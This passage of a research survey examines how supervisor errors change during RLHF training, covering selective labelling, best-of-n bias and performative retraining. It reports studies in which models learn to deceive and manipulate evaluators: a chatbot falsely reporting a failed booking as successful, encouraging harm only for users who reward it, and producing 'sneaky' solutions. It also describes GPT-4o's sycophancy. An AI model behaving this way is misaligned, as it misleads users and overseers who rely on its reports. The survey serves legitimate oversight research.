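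Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions by the starting model, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model after 3,000 training steps, and even more so after 7,000. The decline was steepest on questions that the model often got wrong. The 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements on a balanced, randomly assigned mix of correct and incorrect solutions from every checkpoint.

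The same study found the opposite trend with a different reward. In each round, the researchers trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, then rewarded a much larger "prover" for solutions that the verifier scored highly. They sometimes told the prover to be helpful, which meant its solution also had to be correct, and sometimes to be "sneaky", which meant it had to be wrong. People judged the helpful solutions more accurately with each round, and by the end they judged them as accurately as the starting model's solutions. However, this training produced a lower share of correct answers than training for correctness alone.

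People became less accurate on the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a flawed pilot. Its ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. The evidence that the errors in the solutions changed is firmer. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. In later rounds, the worst portion of a wrong solution still scored very low, but the average portion scored higher, so the flaw had become more localised.

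### When people choose between two good answers

Commercial projects collected human labels over many rounds long before these experiments, but the labels were usually preferences, with no correct answer to check them against. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Labellers rated how much better the preferred reply was. Over time, the share of "negligibly better" or "unsure" ratings rose sharply, and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Meta attributes this to the improving policy, which more often gave labellers two good replies. The policy may not be the only cause, because the prompts also became harder by design and the average conversation grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens.

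Preferences between similar replies are less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". At these rates, if the share of "much better" pairs fell from 60% to 30%, overall consistency would fall from 68% to 63% even if the labellers were just as careful. Such errors often do little harm, as with the close pairs in the second section.

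The reward model's accuracy also depends on the gap between the two replies. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set and on 54.7% of the closest ones. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers similarly found that accuracy fell on pairs in which both replies scored highly. They gave three possible reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and their scores are close together. They also had crowdworkers compare checkpoints of the policy. As they say, this is a rigorous test of the reward model, but it takes the crowdworkers' preferences as the truth, so it can't show whether the crowdworkers themselves make more mistakes as the policy changes.

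### Users as supervisors

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, co-led an earlier study of this incentive, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), which trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users tended to give negative feedback when they were told about the error.

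In another setting, only 2% of users would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged only them. The error rate can rise in this way even if no individual supervisor changes. Suppose those 2% approve every harmful reply and everyone else rejects every one. The FPR is 2% if harmful replies go to users at random, but 100% if the policy sends them only to the 2%. Using a judge model to filter out problematic conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Language models played all the users, so the study shows what a policy can learn from such feedback but doesn't measure how many real people give it.

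In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, among other changes. In tests before release, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well, then began withdrawing it three days later. The users had approved of outputs that more experienced evaluators had doubts about. We can't tell from this case how much the user feedback contributed to the problem, because OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause it.

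### Help from another model

AI assistance could make people better at judging difficult outputs, but it can also pass on the assistant's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. They combined three people's answers to each question by vote. Without AI help, these groups were right 62.5% of the time.

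In one form of assistance, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. Results were similar when Gemini split each question into smaller parts. The researchers warn that these are observational comparisons and may not reflect the effect of assistance alone. If assistance does explain the differences, labellers whose assistant makes the same mistakes as the policy will tend to miss the mistakes that most need catching, even if their average accuracy looks stable.

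### Fewer mistakes to find

If training makes a model's mistakes rarer, evaluators may stop looking for them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites earlier research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on other people's studies, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue" among people who repeatedly have to authorise the actions of AI agents they supervise. They argue that long use of automation also erodes the skills needed to catch mistakes, and that training on the resulting poor feedback could make the problem worse.

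Labellers may also check less for a rational reason. In the model used by *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a person checks an AI's draft labels with effort $e$, which costs them $c(e)$. The draft is wrong with probability $p$, and the person then catches the mistake with probability $q(e)$. If they earn a bonus $B$ whenever the final label is right, checking is worth

$$B\,p\,q(e)-c(e)$$

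to them, and the best level of effort satisfies $B\,p\,q'(e)=c'(e)$. When mistakes become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times larger to keep effort the same. The paper proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's mistakes disappear.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when checking stops being worthwhile in one accounting task. A full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking everything saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The experiment built on this calculation used an AI reviewer, so it isn't evidence about human vigilance.

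Less vigilant labellers don't necessarily approve more mistakes. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a labeller misses 20% of them, the labeller approves 100 wrong outputs. If only 50 are wrong and the labeller misses 40%, the labeller approves 20. But the false positive rate has doubled, so each type of mistake the model still makes is now more likely to be rewarded.

Neither Wen's experiment nor Kirchner's main one could test whether evaluators become less vigilant as incorrect outputs become rare, because both balanced correct and incorrect outputs. Loss of vigilance is therefore unlikely to explain their results, but people labelling a real training run, where incorrect outputs do become rare, might do worse than either study suggests.

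### Telling the explanations apart

If evaluators make more errors as the model is trained, the policy's mistakes may have become subtler, its outputs may have become more persuasive, or the evaluators may have become less vigilant. The remedy depends on the cause. More time or better tools might help with subtle mistakes, but a persuasive policy requires a different reward, and tired evaluators need breaks or known mistakes planted among the outputs.

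A good experiment would start much as Wen and colleagues did. The same evaluators would judge outputs from an early and a late checkpoint in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced each output, and no one would see the same question twice. The researchers would match the outputs for correctness by using only questions that both checkpoints got right or both got wrong. This would show whether the late outputs are harder to judge, but it wouldn't explain why they are.

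To measure vigilance, the researchers could place the same wrong outputs in batches where half the outputs are wrong and in batches where 5% are. Since the wrong outputs are identical, any difference in the FPR would come from the rarity of mistakes. To separate subtlety from persuasion, an editor could rewrite all outputs in the same plain style while keeping every step and every mistake.

| Condition | If mistakes are subtler | If outputs are more persuasive | If evaluators are less vigilant |
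|---|---|---|---|
| Late outputs, half of them wrong | FPR higher than for early outputs | FPR higher than for early outputs | No difference |
| The same, with all outputs in a plain style | Still higher | Difference shrinks | No difference |
| The same wrong outputs, but only 5% of the batch wrong | No further change | No further change | FPR rises |

More than one explanation could be true at once. Wen and colleagues found invented evidence in the reading task and less readable code in the programming task, so their results probably have more than one cause. Invented evidence would be hard to classify because it is both a mistake and a means of persuasion, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand whether the editor should leave it in.

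The vigilance test would take the most time. If only 5% of programs are wrong, getting 200 judgements of wrong programs takes 4,000 judgements in total, or about 670 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole human study.

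## What goes wrong when only the outputs a model samples are labelled?

The error rates in the previous sections all describe outputs that a supervisor has labelled. Most possible outputs never get a label, and earlier labels affect which ones do. A policy can therefore settle on a wrong answer even if the supervisor's error rates never change and Youden's J is well above zero.

### Which labels are missing

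If a policy produces output $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the supervisor labels $n$ of its outputs, the chance that $y$ gets no label is $(1-\pi(y))^n$. For an output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a group of 16 outputs, this chance is 98.4%.

Recommendation systems have the same problem. A news site that shows a reader one list of articles learns how many of them the reader opens, but not how a different list would have done. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call this bandit feedback and contrast it with supervised learning, where one label is enough to score every possible prediction. If a photograph is labelled "truck", all other answers are wrong, whereas a supervisor's approval of one proof gives no information about the proofs the policy didn't write. Using such records to estimate how a different policy would have done is called counterfactual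 estimation. It is hard because the records over-represent whatever the old policy favoured and contain nothing about outputs it never produced.

In courts, this is called the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Judges may also act on information that isn't in the records. Language models are easier to study here, because a researcher can compute exactly how likely the policy was to write each output. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard adjustments for selection often fail even when no information is hidden. If every judge detains every defendant of a certain kind, there are no outcomes for that kind to adjust.

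Earlier labels also distort the averages of the labels collected. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that if a procedure tends to return to options that have done well so far, the average result for each option is, in expectation, too low. With more than two options, the proof needs one further condition. The bias arises because an option with an unlucky start gets few further labels to correct its low average, while an option with a lucky start gets more labels, which pull its average back down towards the truth.

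### How an early error becomes permanent

Suppose that a supervisor approves a correct answer with probability 0.9 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. It labels each answer once. From then on, the policy writes only the answer with the higher average approval, and chooses the correct one in a tie. Nie and colleagues derive the bias after the third label for a procedure of this kind:

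$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2\quad\text{and}\quad-\tfrac12\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1)$$

With $\mu_1=0.9$ and $\mu_2=0.6$, the averages are too low by 2.7 and 1.2 percentage points.

Those biases are small, but the policy can still permanently stop writing the correct answer. With probability $0.1\times0.6=0.06$, the supervisor rejects the correct answer and approves the wrong one. The correct answer's average is then 0, while the wrong answer's average stays above 0 because it includes one approval, so the policy never returns to the correct answer. After a million labels, the recorded approval rate is about 60% for the wrong answer and 0% for the correct one. Labelling errors a little later can have the same result, so the total risk is somewhat above 6%.

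If the supervisor labelled both answers repeatedly, as in a fixed dataset, the wrong answer would have the higher average 2.6% of the time after ten labels each, and less than 0.01% of the time after fifty.

$J$ between these two answers is 0.3, so the equation that Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO predicts that the correct answer will become dominant. But their equation describes the average over many samples, and lock-in comes from chance in a few. Real training is also less abrupt than the greedy rule, since one rejection only makes an answer somewhat less likely. However, the model then samples that answer less often, so it receives fewer labels, and recovery takes longer the further its probability has fallen.

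### Training on approved outputs

Filtered self-training, also called rejection fine-tuning, is a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. The policy writes many outputs, the developer keeps those that the supervisor approves, and the policy learns to imitate them. If a share $p$ of the outputs was correct, the share among the kept ones is

$$\frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

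The supervisor in the worked example starts with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 11.8%. On a prompt where half of the outputs are correct, 88% of the outputs it approves are correct. On a prompt where only 5% are correct, that share falls to 29%, so most of what the policy imitates is wrong. An audit of the pooled data could easily miss this. With 1,000 outputs per prompt, the supervisor approves 509 on the easier prompt and 157 on the harder one, and 74% of all the approved outputs are correct.

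Even 29% is an improvement on 5%, and a developer can repeat the process. If the policy reproduces the kept outputs exactly, $k$ rounds of filtering give

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,a(y)^k$$

where $a(y)$ is the acceptance function, as before. The table follows the harder prompt for two supervisors with the same initial rates. One approves every wrong output with probability 11.8%. The other is the supervisor from the worked example, which always approves the 2% of wrong outputs that are convincing and approves 10% of the rest.

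| Rounds of filtering | Correct, if false positives are random | Correct, if false positives are systematic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 96% | 65% |
| 10 | 100% | 48% |

Filtering also throws away the labels on rejected outputs, which turn out to be useful. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model to shorten strings of symbols by known rewriting rules, so that a program could check every step. The reward depended only on the final symbol. Some successful outputs contained invalid steps, and filtered self-training taught the model to copy them along with everything else. GRPO produced far fewer. In a group of $G$ outputs with $n$ successes, where a given kind of step appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures, GRPO's push towards that step is proportional to

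$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose a group of 16 outputs has four successes, and an invalid step appears in two of the successes and nine of the 12 failures. The step's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is $0.5-0.75=-0.25$, so GRPO discourages it, while filtered self-training includes it in half of its examples. The comparison with failures helps only if the invalid step is more common among them. If a convincing mistake is approved every time, it never appears among the failures, so GRPO would not discourage it either.

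### Choosing the highest score

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the highest score is likely to be partly due to luck, an effect called the winner's curse. If the true quality of outputs and the error in their scores are independent and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 scores is about 2.5 points above the average. Half of that lead is error, so the true quality of the chosen output is only about 1.25 points above the average.

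The winning score in best-of-$n$ sampling is too high, whereas the averages in Nie and colleagues' setting are too low. The biases differ because a lucky option in their setting gets more labels, which bring its average back down, while the lucky output in best-of-$n$ sampling gets no second label to correct its score. Scoring the winner again with fresh, independent error would give an unbiased estimate, but would require one more label.

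Preference pairs can have the same problem. Some developers have a reward model score several outputs, then train on the pair with the highest and lowest scores. If eight outputs are equally good and their scores differ only because of error, the gap between the top and bottom scores still averages 2.85 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that size implies that people would prefer the higher-scoring output about 95% of the time, although the true figure is 50%. If quality varies as much as the error does, choosing the extremes makes the order more reliable but still exaggerates the size of the gap. The top and bottom of eight are then in the right order about 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a random pair.

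Systematic errors are worse, because selecting the highest-scoring output favours them. Under the worked example's acceptance function, a convincingly wrong output scores higher than every correct one. Only 1% of the starting policy's outputs are convincingly wrong, but the best of 16 is convincingly wrong 15% of the time, and the best of 64 is 47% of the time. Scoring the selected output again with the same supervisor would only confirm the choice.

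### Correct answers that the policy never writes

GRPO learns nothing when every output in a group gets the same reward, including when every output fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a policy therefore learns least from the prompts it can't yet solve.

Rad and colleagues use the term "support barrier" for the limit on prompts that a policy never solves. The term is not strictly accurate, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?*. In practice, the limit depends on whether the correct answer is probable enough to appear in a feasible number of samples.

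This argument assumes a supervisor that makes no false positives. With a false positive rate of 11.8%, the supervisor approves at least one output in a group of 16 wrong ones 87% of the time. The group then produces an update that reinforces a mistake, so a prompt that is too hard for the policy harms training rather than only wasting computation.

### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

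Researchers have argued since 2025 about how tight this limit is. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. On 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, the researchers found that at least one of its solutions was sound, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

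In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues replied that a model trained for longer can find strategies that its base model cannot reach. Wu and colleagues then tested the resulting models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. One model solved 48 questions that its base model had not, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had. Many of the gains in single-attempt accuracy were still large. On a hard graph-colouring task, it rose from 12% to 96%, although both models solved every problem with 2,048 attempts.

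Later studies of released models mostly support the sceptics. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points to accuracy on any of four test sets, after subtracting those that only the original could solve. The rest of the gains came from finishing within the length limit and from getting familiar kinds of problem right more often. Yang counted a problem as beyond a model after just eight wrong answers, so a problem could easily look newly solvable when it was not. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

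Controlled experiments show that training can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' task, the base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16. It had learned to combine several legal rewriting steps into one, which made its solutions short enough to fit the length limit. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both gains and losses. After training on mathematics, one model's pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on a planning task that it had rarely solved before, but pass@1024 in mathematics itself usually fell. The trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

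An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) explains much of the disagreement. Qu taught three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly, then used reinforcement learning to train them on problems that combined both. Before the reinforcement learning, some versions of each model had seen a few hundred worked examples of the combined problems.

| Model | Worked combinations seen | Solved at first attempt, before RL | After RL |
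|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |

Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for it to improve even though it had not solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar pattern in algebra, where reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer chains but achieved nothing when the model had seen no combined problems.

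Much of the dispute is therefore about how rare a success has to be before it counts as new. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it may not be zero. Cheng and colleagues' training runs generated about 1.6 million outputs each, so a strategy that appears once in 100,000 outputs would still turn up about 16 times. The policy can build on even a few successes to solve problems that the base model would practically never solve, but outcome rewards alone have nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Most of these experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show where the limit is for the largest models and longest runs.

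A model also can't learn to exploit a supervisor's mistakes on outputs it never samples, which is why the model that never wrote "python" couldn't exploit Egashira and colleagues' verifier. Wider exploration also gives a policy more chances to find those mistakes.

### The cost of labelling more widely

Forced exploration is the most direct remedy. In the lock-in example, the policy could choose between the two answers at random 10% of the time. The correct answer would then get 5% of the labels. Two approvals, which would typically take about 40 labels, would lift its average from 0 to 67%, above the wrong answer's 60%. But 5% of outputs would always be the wrong answer, even after the policy had learned which was right. More refined methods give a bonus to options with few labels and reduce it as labels arrive. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, one such method reliably found the best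 option, while the greedy rule could stay stuck on a worse one.

A language model has too many possible outputs to try them all, so developers mainly explore by sampling more outputs or sampling more randomly. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 outputs per prompt instead of eight improved pass@$k$ slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. More randomness at test time also helped only a little. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* proposed increasing the number of outputs per prompt after the gains from prolonged training had levelled off.

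Sampling more can backfire if the supervisor makes false positives. If 0.1% of a policy's outputs to a prompt are correct, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding a correct one. At the worked example's initial rates, the supervisor would approve about 3 correct outputs and about 350 wrong ones among those 3,000. Most approved outputs would be correct only if the FPR were below about 0.09%. Exploration on hard problems therefore requires a much more accurate supervisor than training on easy ones does.

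Inverse-probability weighting corrects for how often the policy sampled each output. If the supervisor gave output $y_i$ the reward $r_i$, and the policy that wrote it did so with probability $p_i$, the estimated reward of another policy $\pi$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

The importance weights described earlier for reward models work the same way. In the lock-in example with 10% exploration, each label on the neglected answer would count 20 times. This removes the downward bias but makes the estimate noisy. After 1,000 labels in total, the estimated approval rate of the neglected correct answer would have a standard error of 13 percentage points, compared with 1 point if all 1,000 labels had gone to that answer. One mistaken approval of a rare output can also count as much as hundreds of ordinary labels.

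Swaminathan and Joachims limit this by capping the weights, which brings back some of the bias, and by penalising policies whose estimated reward is too uncertain. The penalty favours policies similar to the old one, so it gives up some possible improvement for reliability. Neither method can make up for outputs that the old policy never tried. Swaminathan and Joachims note that when such gaps exist, learning can stay suboptimal even with unlimited data, and that the most important factor is how well the old policy explored the good outputs.

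Outputs from another source can fill those gaps. Cai, Fang and colleagues sampled each training problem 256 times with three random seeds to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, and had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 of them. The model trained on these solutions before an ordinary round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than at the start, whereas ordinary training had lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models could solve 226 of the 538 test problems that the original models had failed to solve, but could no longer solve 38 others. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) likewise reports that teacher-guided training scored 10 points higher than plain GRPO at pass@256.

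This method only works if there is a teacher that is good at the problems the policy can't solve. The policy may also copy the teacher's mistakes. And imitation alone can do worse than reinforcement learning when the model gets only one attempt. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same dataset with each method. With one attempt, imitation scored 36.0% on a benchmark and reinforcement learning 40.8%, but with 256 attempts imitation scored 66.9% and reinforcement learning 55.2%.

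A developer can also use labels where they are most likely to change a decision. Suppose the wrong answer has 60 approvals out of 100 labels, and the correct answer has only one label, a rejection. Another label on the wrong answer would move its average by less than one percentage point. A second label on the correct answer would, with probability 0.9, raise its average from 0 to 50%. Labelling the correct answer again is therefore the obvious choice, but the greedy rule would never do it.

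Outputs chosen for labelling in this way no longer represent what the policy usually writes, so an error rate measured on their labels can't be used as an estimate of the error rate in training. If the selection favours outputs that are hard to judge, the supervisor will probably make more mistakes. To measure error rates, the developer would need a separate random sample of the policy's outputs and would have to pay for those labels as well.

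## Does collecting fresh labels from the current model solve the problem?

Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs can keep a reward model up to date with the supervisor's judgements, but they can't correct the supervisor's mistakes. Theory from imitation learning and forecasting explains both points, and experiments on preference data mostly agree.

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

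In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert, for example by steering a car in a video game as a skilled player would. The simplest method records a fixed dataset of the situations the expert meets, called states, and the expert's actions in them, then trains a classifier to predict the action from the state. But once the learner drives, its own actions determine which states come next.

Suppose the learner makes a mistake in 1% of the expert's states, and each mistake takes the car off the road. The expert never left the road, so the data contain no examples of how to get back. If the learner never recovers, it will spend an average of about 37 steps off the road in a 100-step drive, compared with about 0.53 in a 10-step drive. A drive ten times as long therefore has about 70 times as many steps off the road.

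Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. If the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in a share $e$ of the expert's states, and each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, the total expected cost $C$ satisfies

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+T^2e$$

On some problems the extra cost really does grow with $T^2$. Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

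1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the expert's states and actions.
2. The learner drives, and a program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken.
4. The learner trains again on all the states collected so far and returns to step 2.

With enough rounds and enough driving in each, and a suitably curved training penalty, at least one of the learned policies satisfies

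$$C(\hat\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+uTe_N+\text{constant}$$

Here $e_N$ is the average penalty of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can return to the road within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the expert can't, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

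DAgger assumes that the expert can label any state, including states the expert would never have reached, and it treats the expert's action as correct by definition. The penalty $e_N$ measures disagreement with the expert, so if the expert drives badly once the car is off the road, the learner will be taught to do the same. Supervisors in RLHF also provide less information than this expert, because they say which output they prefer but don't usually write the right one.

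### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies models whose predictions change the data. For example, if a bank expects an applicant to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper describes this influence with a distribution map $\mathcal D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data after a model with parameters $\theta$ is deployed.

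In RLHF, $\theta$ can stand for the reward model's parameters and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the labelled outputs of a policy trained against that reward model. If $\theta_t$ are the parameters after $t$ rounds, then in the next round developers collect fresh labels from $\mathcal D(\theta_t)$ and choose $\theta_{t+1}$ to minimize the average penalty for mispredicting them.

Whether this process settles depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The strong-convexity constant $\gamma$ measures how sharply the penalty curves upwards around its minimum, and the smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast the penalty's slope changes as the data or parameters change. If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, repeated retraining converges to a single point $\theta_{PS}$:

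$$\|\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\|\le\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|$$

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.5, ten rounds of retraining remove 99.9% of the initial distance. Perdomo and colleagues also construct examples in which retraining never converges because one of the conditions fails.

The end point is performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the data it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest penalty when each model is judged on its own data. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, analyse a family of problems where the two differ. In one case, a model predicts the number $\theta$, and the outcome has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $1+0.5\theta$. Higher predictions make the outcome more variable, and the expected squared error is

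$$R(\theta)=(\theta-1)^2+(1+0.5\,\theta)^2$$

For any fixed dataset, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean, so retraining moves to $\theta=1$ and stays there. The error there is $1.5^2=2.25$, which is 25% above the minimum of $0.36+1.44=1.80$ at $\theta=0.4$. This happens even though the convergence condition holds, since $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.5 and $\gamma/\beta$ is 1. Nobody can tell from data collected at $\theta=1$ that a lower prediction would have made the outcomes less variable. Adding a penalty of $1.5\,\theta^2$ would make retraining settle at $\theta=0.4$, but choosing that penalty requires knowing how the data change with the model.

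In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never give a reason to change the model. The policy in the previous section that locked in a wrong answer had reached such a point.

In RLHF, neither kind of point guarantees correct outputs. A reward model that perfectly predicts the supervisor's approval is stable because new labels won't change it. This holds even if the policy writes mostly convincing mistakes, as in the worked example.

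A performatively optimal reward model could be even worse, because it could reduce its own prediction error by leading the policy to write only convincingly wrong outputs. The supervisor always approves these outputs, so their labels are perfectly predictable. Correct outputs are approved only 90% of the time, so their labels remain somewhat uncertain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering error "steering", as distinct from learning to predict the existing data better.

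### Which conditions do language models fail to meet?

Neural networks generally violate strong convexity, because their penalty is not a bowl-shaped function of their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead require the penalty to be strongly convex in the model's predictions, which holds for common penalties such as squared error. In exchange, they need stricter assumptions about the data. The data produced by every model must cover the same possibilities. One way to meet their remaining condition is to keep density ratios within fixed limits, but these ratios can be enormous for long texts.

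The policy's response to the reward model may also be too strong. In the tilted model from the third section, raising one output's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds against any other output by $e^{0.1\lambda}$, which is 1.2 at $\lambda=2$ but 55 at $\lambda=40$. If a policy always produces the highest-scoring output, even a tiny change in the scores can change which output it produces. A strong KL penalty therefore helps keep the feedback weak.

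The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails when each round of training continues from the previous policy, because the outputs then depend on earlier reward models too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a "stateful" variant in which the data also depend on the previous distribution.

Some recent results need much weaker assumptions about the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) studies no-regret algorithms, whose average penalty approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. It proves that choosing at random among all the models such an algorithm has deployed gives a stable mixture for any distribution map. DAgger's guarantee uses the same idea.

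One of their examples shows why it helps to keep old data. The outcome is 1 if the model predicts one half or less, and 0 if it predicts more. A model retrained only on the latest data alternates forever between predicting 0 and 1, and its squared error is always 1. A model retrained on all the data so far predicts the running average, which approaches one half, and its squared error approaches 0.25. No single model is stable here, but a mixture of predictions just above and just below one half nearly is. Keeping old data also averages out sampling noise. Kabra and Patel show that a model retrained on a new batch of the same size each round can fluctuate indefinitely, even when the underlying process would settle.

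However, reaching stability can take many rounds. For general convex penalties, the guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ deployments, so a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly $d\log(1/\text{gap})$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the gap has to be very small. Neither figure is much use for a neural network with billions of parameters, whose penalty isn't convex anyway. For comparison, Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in 14 batches.

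Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. He assumes that the average outcome for input $x$ is

$$\alpha f^*(x)+\beta h(x)$$

where $h$ is the deployed model's prediction, $f^*$ is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the two influences. With suitable regularisation, a penalty that limits the size of the predictions, retraining converges to a multiple of $f^*$ even if $\beta$ is much larger than $\alpha$. If clicks on a website depend 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on quality, for instance, repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

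Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on their own text. If every round of training data contains 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the latest model, the model's distance from the human distribution shrinks by 10% per round, so about 90% of it is gone after 22 rounds. This calculation assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit the data exactly.

For preference labels, though, the stable signal is the supervisor's judgement, which may be wrong. Suppose the supervisor scores every confident answer half a point too high. Neither this bonus nor the answer's real quality depends on the model, so retraining would preserve both.

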